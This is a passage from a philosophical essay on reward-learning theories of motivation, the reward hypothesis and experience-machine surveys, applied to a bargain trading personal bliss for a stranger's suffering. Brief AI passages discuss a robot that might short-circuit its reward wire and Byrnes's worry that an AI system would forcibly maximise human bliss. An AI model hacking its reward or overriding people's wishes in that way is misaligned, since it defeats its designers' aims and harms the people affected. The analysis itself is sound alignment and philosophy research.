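Byrnes then varied the pill. If it would really lead the mathematician to understand something important and win the admiration of people he respects, Byrnes expects him to take it, even if the Riemann hypothesis stays unproved. Byrnes expects the mathematician to refuse a pill that gives him a false memory of having proved it, or one that produces only the good feeling, as cocaine might. If someone secretly told him the proof and let him take the credit, Byrnes thinks at least some mathematicians would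 agree, while the rest would dislike the thought of being admired under false pretences. These are Byrnes's guesses about how people would choose, so they illustrate his theory but don't test it.

The reader suggested a simpler case. One button makes a rabbit disappear painlessly, and the other makes it disappear painfully. After pressing either one, you take a pill that makes you forget, so your future feelings will be the same. You can still prefer the painless button because of how you feel about the two plans now. Byrnes agreed that his theory allows this. When someone thinks of going to the candy store, he said, the idea of eating candy becomes active in her mind and makes the trip seem good. She can also predict how she will feel afterwards, but she doesn't have to.

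The reader was still not convinced that learning within one life could make anyone care about the world. He imagined an environment where any mistake is fatal. No individual could learn there by trial and error, but a species could adapt, because some of its members would survive. He proposed that our attachment to reality comes mostly from evolution and culture, and that individual learning adds only a little. He inferred from his not wanting cocaine that reinforcement learning within a human life is "not the full story".

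Byrnes reasoned in the opposite direction. He was confident that the brain is a reinforcement learner and knew that he did not want highly addictive drugs, so he inferred that reinforcement learning does not imply wanting them. The refusal refutes the theory that the brain is a reinforcement learner only if the theory predicts that an intelligent learner will want the drug before trying it, and the two sides disagreed about whether it does.

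Byrnes agrees with the reader that evolution matters. He thinks it gave people a fear of heights, which works as a negative reward, and that people then learn many clever ways to stay away from cliffs. He also allows that evolution installed some reflexes, such as vomiting, outside the main learning system. The reader wanted to explain people's attachment to real things as a direct product of evolution, while Byrnes thinks evolution mostly supplied rewards from which people learn such attachments.

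The reader's best objection was that this learning seems very delicate. Suppose a robot receives reward when someone presses a red button. A stupid robot might be satisfied with a video of the button. A cleverer one would want the real button pressed, and an even cleverer one might notice the wire behind the wall and want to short-circuit it. It isn't obvious why the robot would learn to care about the button rather than the video or the wire.

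Byrnes answered that the video would soon lose its appeal, because no reward would follow. He compared the robot to a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she used to love, finds she no longer enjoys it and turns it off. Short-circuiting the wire would bring reward, so a robot that did it once would want to do it again. But a robot that has only ever cared about the button could see shorting the wire as a disaster, even if it knew how the wiring worked, because doing so would destroy the button and stop the robot from caring about it. This explains how a learner can remain attached to the button, though whether a particular learner does depends on what it happens to try.

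Another reader brought up a captured Communist revolutionary who lets his captors torture him to death rather than reveal a secret. The reader thought talking to escape the pain would be the human equivalent of reward hacking. He suggested that evolution had given people something like a goal about the world, which they partly learn and which can then become fixed. Byrnes preferred a simpler explanation, in which the pain is a negative reward, his comrades' admiration is a positive one, and the prisoner does whatever seems most motivating on balance. If the prisoner dies keeping the secret, he never enjoys that admiration, so the thought of it must have rewarded him beforehand.

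### Could the account explain any choice?

Byrnes said that the revolutionary might or might not talk, depending on how the rewards balanced out, so his theory is compatible with both outcomes. The same is true of Beth, whose choice depends on how bad she finds the thought of the victim. Unless somebody can measure that separately, the theory has the same flaw as the claim that people choose the plan they find most pleasant to contemplate.

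Rachlin complained that psychologists kept adding new pleasures to explain new behaviour, and Byrnes faces a similar problem with rewards. The reader who raised the example of the revolutionary asked what would stop a group of friends from admiring one another all day. Byrnes replied that people do enjoy such friendships, but admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone who feels important to you, and a person who will admire you whatever you do gradually stops feeling important. This seems true of many people, but it adds the admirer's importance to the theory as another adjustable quantity.

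Byrnes's explanation of indifference is also flexible, since either very weak or very strong sympathy reward could produce it. One reader of *Social drives 2* described having almost no concern for others' distress and a strong need to be liked. Byrnes suggested that she might feel the concern without noticing it, or that it had once been so painful that she had learned to shut it out. He compared people in distress to rubbish in a park. Someone may pick up one piece of litter to make the park pleasant again, but will probably walk somewhere else if a whole dumpster has spilled. He added that people who feel no discomfort at all will not help either.

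Nobody can yet settle such cases by examining the reward function. Byrnes said in April 2025 that nobody knew how its social part worked. He has proposed a circuit in the brain's hypothalamus, but he acknowledges that scientists have not identified the cell groups that are supposed to tell friends from enemies. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk by a researcher who admires Byrnes's synthesis, says the brain's training signals remain "deeply underexplored".

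A single refusal can hardly count against Byrnes's theory, but patterns of choices could. Researchers could estimate how strongly people sympathize from their bodily reactions to strangers in pain, then see whether those with stronger reactions refuse more often to profit from harm. On Byrnes's view, a vivid description of the victim should make refusal more likely, though Herd would expect that too. The forgetting drug gives a better contrast, because it should sway people like Ana, who had expected to feel guilty, but not people like Beth.

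### Looking away

Sympathy reward gives people a reason to stop others from suffering, but it also gives them a reason to stop thinking about that suffering. If Beth can reduce the −70 to −20 by thinking mainly about the happy years, accepting will score 20 and refusing 10, so she will sign. Shifting her attention takes less effort than giving up a lifetime of happiness, so Byrnes has to explain why not everyone does this.

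Byrnes raises the problem himself in *Social drives 1*. People can avoid thinking about a sufferer, or think about her without really seeing her as a person. They can come to regard her as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that she is doing fine. He thinks all of this happens in real life, and Le Guin's citizens do something similar when they find reasons to leave the child in the basement. For him, the interesting question is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend.

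Part of his answer is approval reward, because it is pleasant to imagine being an obviously compassionate person. Anxiety can also force people to attend to something they would rather ignore, and love and an inborn interest in other people may have a similar effect. These explanations are plausible for a friend but less convincing for a distant stranger, whom most people ignore on most days without much anxiety.

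It is harder to look away from the victim's suffering in the bargain than in ordinary life, because the suffering is a stated condition. But on this account, a person who had a week to decide, alone and with no reminder of the victim, should still be more likely to accept than one who had to answer at once. Someone who cared about the victim for her own sake might keep thinking about her that week to get the decision right. Byrnes bases his claims about looking away mainly on everyday observation. Experiments on helping and on learning to spare others bear more directly on this difference.

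### Bliss for everyone

Sympathy reward also fits badly with the refusals because it makes other people's pleasure attractive, whether or not they want it. Byrnes noted in *Social drives 1* that sympathy gives us some motivation to put unhappy people into experience machines against their will, or to slip antidepressants into their drinks. He thinks approval reward pushes the other way and is usually stronger, so people mostly don't want to do such things.

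In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers what would happen if engineers built these rewards into a powerful AI system. He worries that sympathy reward alone would lead the system to maximise bliss ruthlessly, for instance by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. He hopes that something like approval reward would counteract this by making the system take pride in respecting people's wishes.

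The same worry applies to James's version of the bargain. If the woman thinks only about the lost soul, sympathy makes her refuse. If she also imagines the happy millions, sympathy for them favours accepting and could outweigh her sympathy for the lost soul. Byrnes can explain her refusal by saying that one person in agony is easier to picture than a happy crowd, or that she would be ashamed to buy happiness this way. If shame is the reason, sympathy reward did not produce the refusal by itself.

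Shame may depend on the possibility that someone will find out. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he often imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. He wonders whether an agent too powerful ever to be caught would stop imagining this. But he points out that some people are guided by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whose approval nobody can win by deception. He was undecided for a long time. If approval depends on at least an occasional risk of discovery, people should become more willing to accept the bargain as they become surer that nobody will ever know.

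## The view that any consistent preference can be described as reward

Byrnes was unsure whether people would still refuse a bargain that nobody could ever find out about. Someone who holds the reward hypothesis can assign rewards that fit either answer. If the woman refuses even in secret, the other person's suffering has a large negative reward for her. If she signs once she feels safe, the risk of exposure had been stopping her. Richard Sutton, one of the two computer scientists whose proposal Byrnes criticised, stated the hypothesis in 2004. It covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", which includes the purpose of not living well at a stranger's expense. On this view, her refusal shows only that other people's suffering has negative reward for her.

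### The price of perpetual bliss

Suppose the bargain brings bliss worth 10 at every step, ordinary life is worth 2 a step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Endless bliss then adds up to 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 and ordinary life to 200, so accepting is better by 800 if there is no penalty for the victim's suffering. If signing brings a single immediate penalty of more than 800, a reward maximiser refuses. If the penalty instead applies at every step, it only has to exceed 8. With a penalty of 9 a step, accepting adds up to 100 and refusing to 200.

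A penalty that comes later must be larger. If she heard about the suffering 100 steps after signing, discounting would shrink the penalty to about 37 per cent of its size, so it would have to exceed about 2,186.

With discounting, therefore, a large enough single penalty can outweigh perpetual bliss, and the penalty needed rises with patience. At γ = 0.999 it would have to exceed 8,000, and with no discounting no single penalty is large enough. After n steps, accepting would have brought a total of 10n minus the penalty, and refusing 2n. With a penalty of 8,000, the totals are equal after 1,000 steps, and accepting is ahead from then on. A penalty of more than 8 at every step would still make even a perfectly patient woman refuse.

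A good enough offer could outweigh any finite penalty, just as it could outweigh the hedonist's revulsion at signing. A woman with a single penalty of 900 refuses bliss at 10 a step but accepts it at 12, since 1,200 − 900 is more than 200. Many people would deny that any offer would change their minds, although people do put prices on strangers' pain when experimenters offer them money.

### Conditions for a single number

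The belief that such numbers can always be found rests on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern about preferences among gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, used it to work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. The theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good. A woman who thinks her own joy and a stranger's agony simply cannot be compared does not meet this condition.
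- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads to one that pays a banana on heads, when both pay chocolate on tails.
- Continuity: if she ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.

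If and only if her preferences meet all four conditions, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

Utilities belong to whole histories, while rewards arrive one event at a time. It is easy to convert one into the other by letting the reward for an event be the amount by which it changes the utility of everything so far. But then the reward for a pleasant morning may depend on something that happened thirty years ago. Researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues proved that this requires a fifth condition. Putting the same event t in front of two futures A and B must multiply the difference between them by some factor γ(t) from 0 to 1:

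u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The factor may vary from event to event, so the discount rate need not be constant, but it can never be negative.

A person who refuses the bargain could easily break this condition. Suppose she prefers happy years to ordinary ones, but would prefer ordinary ones after signing because she would find it hideous to be happy on those terms. Signing would reverse her preference, which no factor from 0 to 1 can do. A single reward for "a happy day" therefore cannot describe her preferences, but separate rewards for "a happy day" and "a happy day at somebody else's expense" can.

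The forgetting drug limits this solution because, after taking it, she can no longer tell which kind of happy day she is having. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals whose rewards an agent can calculate from its own observations from goals whose rewards an outside observer has to supply. Once she has forgotten, only an outside observer could keep subtracting 9 from her reward at each step. A description based on her own observations would have to apply the whole penalty when she signs.

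### Fairness and character

Some ordinary goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may choose any of four directions but must then always move in that direction. If the agent observes only its position, no reward function makes all four ways of doing this better than every other way of behaving.

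Sharing raises the same difficulty. A mother has one cinema ticket to give away on Saturday and another on Sunday. She wants each of her children, Ann and Tom, to go once and does not care who goes first. Let a be the reward for sending Ann on Saturday and b the reward for sending Tom, and let c and d be the corresponding discounted rewards for Sunday. The two fair plans bring a + d and b + c, while the two unfair plans bring a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the fair plans cannot both bring more reward than either unfair plan. The difficulty disappears if Sunday's reward can depend on who went on Saturday.

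Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours at a time for small environments, which typically had four situations and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, there were some sets for which no Markov reward made exactly the acceptable behaviours best.

Memory does not help with every goal. A woman might want to be someone who would refuse the bargain, even if she knows nobody will ever offer it. If this trait never shows in anything else she does, her life will contain the same events with or without it, so any reward function will give the same total in both cases. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which two behaviours differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences because they treat goals as preferences among histories. That seems reasonable for a delivery robot but less so for people, many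 of whom care what sort of person they are.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives further examples among goals with several objectives, risk-sensitive goals, and "modal" goals, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does.

### Refusing at any odds

Continuity is the main obstacle to describing a strict refuser's preferences as reward. Suppose someone offers the woman a one-in-a-million chance of the bargain and otherwise leaves her life as it is. She should refuse, and a finite penalty explains why, since she thinks the bargain is worse than her present life and even a small chance of it makes her prospects worse.

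The problem arises when the other outcome is better than her present life. Suppose she will certainly have the bliss, and there is a chance q that someone will suffer for it. With the figures above and a penalty of P for the suffering, the gamble is worth 1,000 − qP, and she should take it whenever qP is less than 800. However large P is, she will accept the gamble if the risk is small enough. The risk must be below 16 per cent if P is 5,000, and below one in 100,000 if P is 80 million.

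A woman might take the bliss if nobody could possibly be hurt, but refuse it at every risk above zero. No gamble between harmless bliss and the bargain would be exactly as good to her as ordinary life, so her preferences violate continuity and no real number can serve as her P. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because it would give a 1 per cent risk and a 99 per cent risk the same value, minus infinity, and she surely prefers the 1 per cent risk.

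A defender can describe the strict refuser with two ranked numbers instead of one. She compares plans by the risk to other people first, and by her own pleasure only when the risks are equal. This describes her well, including her preference for the smaller risk. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to allow utilities with several dimensions. But Sutton's hypothesis is about a single number, so it is false for her.

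Or perhaps she ignores small risks, ruling out only plans with more than a 1 per cent risk of hurting someone and choosing the most pleasant of the rest. A concert would bring a pleasure of 5 at no risk and a party a pleasure of 10 at a 2 per cent risk, so she chooses the concert. Then a friend proposes tossing a coin. On heads she goes to the event she has picked, and on tails she stays at home, which brings a pleasure of 0 and no risk. Picking the concert now averages a pleasure of 2.5. Picking the party averages 5, and its risk has fallen to 1 per cent, which she allows, so she switches to the party. This violates independence, because tails brings the same evening either way. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another can break both independence and continuity.

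Real people are also probably less strict than the woman who refuses at every risk. She could not drive to a friend's house for dinner, because that would put pedestrians at a tiny risk for the sake of a pleasant evening. People who say they would refuse the bargain at any odds do drive to dinner. They may object to making a deal over someone's suffering but not to ordinary risks. If so, a fixed penalty of more than 800 for making the deal describes their refusals, however small the risk.

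This reply avoids the counterexample by adding an item to the list of outcomes. One could do the same for almost any choice that seemed to break the conditions, so a hypothesis defended this way rules out very little.

People also break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions in less principled ways, and psychologists, above all Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many examples. Bowling and colleagues answer that goals differ from behaviour, so someone may have consistent goals and pursue them badly. But if behaviour is a poor guide to goals, the woman's refusal is weaker evidence for any particular set of numbers.

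### Many reward functions for one refusal

Even for a perfectly consistent woman, very different numbers produce the same refusal. With γ at 0.99 and ordinary life at 2 a step, all of these do:

| Reward function | Accepting | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss at 10 a step, penalty of 900 for the harm | 100 | 200 |
| Bliss at 10 a step, bonus of 900 for turning the offer down | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Bliss at only 1 a step, nothing for the harm | 100 | 200 |

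A woman whose reward includes the penalty cares about the harm, one whose reward includes the bonus is proud of refusing, and one who scores bliss at 1 a step places little value on it. We could distinguish them by making further offers. Only the woman who places little value on bliss would refuse it when it harmed nobody, and the proud woman would seek out offers of bliss at others' expense so that she could refuse them.

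Some differences between reward functions never show up in choices. A second reward function could give the woman an extra 891 when somebody makes her the offer, then take away 900 at the next step whatever she answers. A reward one step later is multiplied by 0.99, so the 900 counts as 891, the changes cancel, and every plan keeps its ranking. The second function includes a thrill and a letdown that the first lacks, but nobody could tell which one she has by watching what she does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which changes of this kind leave the best behaviour unaffected.

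In 2000 Ng and Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Abel and colleagues observe that it often identifies only a class of equivalent functions. A function that gives 0 to everything fits any behaviour, since every choice is then equally good. The method has still been influential in AI research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists it among techniques that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well, an assumption the paper disputes.

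In principle, more evidence would narrow the choice of reward function. Bowling and colleagues prove that when the five conditions hold, the reward function is unique apart from its scale. But finding it would require knowing the woman's preferences among all possible histories and all gambles between them, including many that nobody could offer her. The result would still summarize her preferences without showing what produced them.

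The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. A reward of 1 per radio describes his behavior perfectly, yet he doesn't seem to want anything. A woman who refused the bargain in the same mechanical way would get the same −900 as one who was horrified by it.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, makes the related complaint that utility functions treat a preference as a black box, which suits economists who only need to model what people choose. He mentions an experiment in which children pointed at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and received the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats even though they understood the rule. A utility function fitted to their pointing would imply that they preferred fewer treats, when they probably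 could not stop themselves from pointing at what they wanted.

### From description to cause

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts covering situations in which we have received rewards, and that the good or bad feeling attached to a concept may partly record how much reward the brain expects. This proposal does more than describe preferences, because it implies that the feeling should spread to related situations. Someone attacked on a particular street may come to dread the thought of walking there. A woman who felt terrible after profiting from a friend's misfortune should dislike similar deals, even ones new to her. Simply assigning a reward number to each deal has no such implication, since a new deal's number need not be related to the others.

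To show that reward causes the refusal, researchers would have to find a quantity in the woman's brain that they could measure independently of her choice. It should fall when she pictures the victim, and raising it artificially should make her more willing to sign. It should also affect what she learns, so that after hearing she had hurt someone, she would avoid whatever had led to it. These measurements could distinguish the horrified woman from the proud one before either had turned down a second offer.

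Turner's account of how reward shapes a learner is also a causal claim. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he says it is usually inappropriate to treat reward as a score for how good an outcome is. The reward hypothesis requires only such scores, so it could be true of a woman whose brain contained no reward signal.

### Schroeder's theory of desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder agrees with Carolyn Morillo that a single structure, the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, causes the actions and pleasures we associate with desire. Morillo identified the system's activity with pleasure, but Schroeder thinks pleasure is only one of its effects, partly because rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes. In his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning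 by reward.

He later developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly. On their account, anything that triggers this kind of learning is a reward, and to want something for its own sake is to be organised so that it counts as a reward. Aversions work the same way, through a punishment system. In one example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds by strengthening the tendency to take that step, he wanted the smile or something it stands for, such as her approval.

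On this theory, the woman who refuses the bargain is averse to strangers' suffering if the thought of it triggers a punishing signal from which she learns. Byrnes's sympathy reward would count as such a signal. A woman who refused without one, like the man with the radios, would not have this aversion, although the same reward numbers would fit her choice. Koi explains in *Review of In Praise of Desire* that Arpaly and Schroeder regard acting morally as acting on desires for the right things. The woman who refuses therefore doesn't have to overcome her desires in order to do the decent thing.

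Schroeder's theory oddly implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel would have desires as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. A reviewer of his *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he makes hunger merely instrumental. A hungry child reaching for a roll would want it only as a means to keeping her blood sugar and other bodily levels steady, but surely she wants more than that for its own sake. The reviewer also thinks Schroeder confuses two meanings of "reward". In everyday speech people earn rewards or work for them knowingly, whereas in psychology a reward is whatever strengthens behaviour. If so, a theory of what strengthens behaviour may not be a theory of desire.

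The reviewer considers the neuroscience less settled than Schroeder suggests. About 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when controlling them seems possible. The dopamine signal may therefore reflect opportunity or challenge more than the satisfaction of desire.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of it. The system both registers the reward an animal receives and predicts the reward to come, and Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the part that registers it. In one of Pober's examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but tries some out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it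 far too sweet. The original theory implies that Marge had wanted the frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted the chocolate.

Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. They also don't identify desires with predictions, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that a desire has to move someone before she gets what she wants, and only the predicting side of the reward system is active early enough to do that. In his version, to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding.

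The difference matters for the woman who has never taken cocaine. If cocaine would reward her, the original theory seems to imply that she already wants it, or wants something it would give her. Arpaly and Schroeder might reply that a drug which acts directly on the learning signal need not satisfy any desire. On Pober's version, she wants cocaine only if her reward system already expects a reward from it, and believing it would feel wonderful is not that kind of expectation.

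### Inborn rewards and learned desires

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) defines a person's reward function as her inborn disposition to treat things as having value for the purpose of learning. This makes it narrower than her desires. It covers food, injury and some social contact, but not ice cream, books or particular friendships, which people have to learn to value. He specifies "inborn" because learned values also affect later learning. Schroeder, by contrast, can count a learned value as a desire once it drives learning by itself.

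The −900 that describes a refusal may therefore not be in the woman's reward function in Butlin's sense. She may have been born with nothing more specific than a liking for company and a dislike of crying, and have learned the rest. In that case, a researcher who inferred the penalty from her choices and called it her reward function would be mistaking a result of her learning for one of its starting points.

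Butlin asked which human values AI systems should learn to serve, and considered whether a life that scored highly on a person's reward function would be good for her. He thought such a life might include friendship, knowledge and achievement, since making progress in learning also seems to be rewarding. But he doubted that the concept of a reward function fits people well. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward from outside, while an animal has to judge from its perceptions how rewarding its situation is and then produce the signal itself. If the agent is only the part of the brain that receives the signal, electrical stimulation could provide a life full of reward.

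He also doubted that each person has exactly one reward function. Many researchers think the brain learns values through several systems, which may not share the same rewards. Reinforcement learning may also turn out to be a poor model of human choice. If the woman's habits and her plans depended on different rewards, one system could lead her to sign and the other to refuse. A single set of numbers might still fit whatever she did, even though neither system would be using those numbers.

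## Whether people refuse bliss that harms no one

We can find numbers that fit a refusal of the bargain without learning how much of the refusal is due to the victim. To find out, we can ask whether people would accept bliss that harms nobody. If they would, those who refuse the bargain are probably refusing because of the harm. If they would refuse harmless bliss too, they want something besides pleasure for themselves, and the victim may be only part of the reason they would refuse the bargain.

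### Nozick's machine

The best-known offer of harmless bliss comes from *The Experience Machine* (1974), by the philosopher Robert Nozick. You float in a tank while a machine stimulates your brain to give you any experience you like. You seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and you don't know you are in a tank. Every two years you come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library.

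Nozick tried to remove the obvious reasons for refusing to plug into his experience machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. You may feel some distress just before plugging in, but that is trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss. He expected people to refuse anyway, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

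He gave three reasons for refusing. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had spent years in the tank was brave or kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagined a machine that would turn you into whoever you wanted to be, and another that would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He was most disturbed that these machines would live our lives for us.

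In 1989 Nozick described a version of the experience machine in which the user plugs in for life, without breaks. He wrote that few of us would want our children to have a happy life in which their friends secretly sneered at them and their spouses deceived them. Someone living that life enjoys his friends' admiration because he thinks it is real. As in Butler's example of food and appetite, his pleasure depends on wanting something other than pleasure.

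Nozick was asking what makes a life good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that his argument needs a step from what most people want to what is good for them. An argument against a theory of motivation doesn't need that step. If someone believes the machine would bring her more pleasure and still refuses, she is not choosing the future she expects to be most pleasant, even if her reasons are foolish. So the surveys may still be evidence against psychological hedonism even if a bias makes them unreliable as evidence about the good life.

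### People who are already in the machine

Most people refuse Nozick's offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reports putting the 1974 wording to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, 66 of whom (84 per cent) preferred reality. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with reality. A few said they had responsibilities to other people, and 9 per cent of the refusers thought coming out of the machine every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could give.

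They may also have preferred the life they had. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the offer. He asked participants to imagine being told that they had spent their whole life so far in a machine. The wording, which *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, includes an apology for connecting them instead of someone else. They could go back to their real life, or stay connected and have the conversation removed from their memory.

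De Brigard gave each version to 24 students. In one version, real life meant a maximum security prison, and all but three chose to stay in the machine, as one would expect, since almost anyone would avoid prison. In another, real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Only half chose to leave, which is surprising because reality and luxury both favoured leaving.

De Brigard and Weijers attribute it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 per cent swapped when offered the chance for free. People also tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose a woman's present life is worth 10 a day to her and life in Monaco would be worth 18. If she counts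 what she gives up at double its value, she weighs a loss of 20 against a gain of 18, so she stays. She would turn down Nozick's machine for the same reason if life in it were worth 18 a day.

This weakens Nozick's conclusion, since she might refuse his machine without caring about reality. Her refusal is still a problem for the hedonist, because she is giving up 8 a day. In Monaco she might miss her old life enough to cancel the gain, but in Nozick's machine she would think her life was real and have nothing to miss. The hedonist would have to say that the thought of losing her present life is unpleasant now, which is the version of hedonism that is hard to refute.

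In the reversed offer, a person who leaves the machine also loses everyone she has ever known, as the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011. *A response to experience machine* nevertheless credits De Brigard with removing the worry about abandoning one's family. Smith tested a version that stressed having to start life anew on people in two countries, a more varied group than De Brigard's students. In Smith's group, 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent of the students, who had been given a similar version. People who stay may therefore be attached to their friends and not just to what is familiar.

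De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, returns to the reversed case, adds risk aversion as another explanation, and points to people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Users of Second Life meet real people there and can log off. Their enjoyment is good evidence that people can be happy in artificial surroundings, but much weaker evidence that they would give up real company for good.

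### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's wording makes the machine the familiar option, so it biases people towards the machine instead of against it. Weijers tried to avoid both biases with a scenario in which a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family, assume that the machine worked perfectly, and say which life would be best for Boris himself. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 54.5 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's original scenario.

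Weijers had made the changes in stages. In his 2018 slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, removing distractions from Nozick's wording raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. On these figures, attachment to one's present life is only one of several influences on people's answers.

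The Boris question is weak evidence about motivation because it asks what would be good for someone else. Someone could sincerely recommend the machine to Boris but refuse to enter it themselves.

Rowland objected that people who chose the machine for Boris might also value reality, but give pleasure more weight. Rowland therefore asked 81 people recruited online to choose between a real life and an equally happy one in the machine, and 73 chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

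The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this survey as badly flawed because nobody could answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation saying so, and that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly. The reply is reasonable, but even a very slight preference for reality would determine the choice when the lives are otherwise equal. Someone who values reality as much as 1 unit of pleasure would choose it when the pleasures are equal, but would choose the machine if it offered 8 more units. Rowland's result suggests that most people care about reality to some extent, but it does not show that they would give up much pleasure for it.

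### Keeping real company

In 2018 Weijers asked 140 American adults whether it would be best for themselves to enter the machine. Inside, they would enjoy the company of "enhanced versions" of their favourite people but would never meet a real person again. He told them to ignore the effects on their families, and 42 per cent said they should accept. When he asked another 101 people to imagine that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not they accepted, 68 per cent said they should.

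Duty to family should not explain the difference, since both groups were told to ignore it. Many people apparently refuse the machine because they want to be with the people they love and would not accept improved copies instead. So even when nobody gets hurt, a refusal may depend on other people. But someone could want their sister's company without wanting her to be well.

A hedonist can explain the difference too. Life outside the machine is much less pleasant without friends or family, so the machine's advantage in pleasure is larger in the second version. To separate the two explanations, Weijers would have had to make the lonely life outside as pleasant as the sociable one.

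He also found that people were more likely to accept the first offer if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week. He tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance.

### A pill instead of a machine

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that changes only a person's feelings and leaves her job, friends and view of the world as they were. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of their participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. The encyclopedia compares the pill's effect to that of amphetamines or cocaine, and suggests that people who object to it want their feelings to suit their circumstances. For example, a woman might not want to feel wonderful at her father's funeral.

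The pill is a better comparison for the bargain than the machine, because the bargain, like the pill, can bring happiness in the course of ordinary life. Nearly half of the participants did not accept the pill, even though it harmed nobody. If the bargain came as a pill, these people might refuse it without considering the victim.

A fair test would offer people the same happiness with and without a victim. If, hypothetically, 47 per cent refused the harmless version and 90 per cent refused the harmful one, the victim would account for the 43-percentage-point difference. The happiness in both versions should come from real friendships and interesting work, so that nobody refuses it for being artificial.

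### Silverstein's reply

In 2000 Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism against Nozick by explaining why people want reality. According to the encyclopedia, he held that pleasure determines how all our desires form, and that even our preference to stay out of the experience machine is ultimately a pursuit of pleasure.

For example, a girl might trust a false friend and be miserable when she finds out. She might also persuade herself that she has passed an exam, then spend the summer unhappy after learning that she failed. If knowing the truth brings her more pleasure over the years than being deceived, she could come to want the truth. As an adult, she might then refuse the machine, even though being deceived there would never harm her.

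Even if all of that is correct, the woman may now want the truth for its own sake, like Stich's teenage runner, who still wants his daily run after giving up on the Olympics. If she valued the truth only because it saved her from nasty surprises, she should stop caring about it and plug in once she hears that the machine has no such surprises.

Silverstein's reply may correctly explain where her desire came from, but it does not show that the desire is for pleasure. Turner and Garson could accept the same history. The reply is more useful for Silverstein's own purpose of defending the view that only pleasure makes a life good. If we want reality only because it used to bring us pleasure, our wanting it is poor evidence that reality is good in itself.

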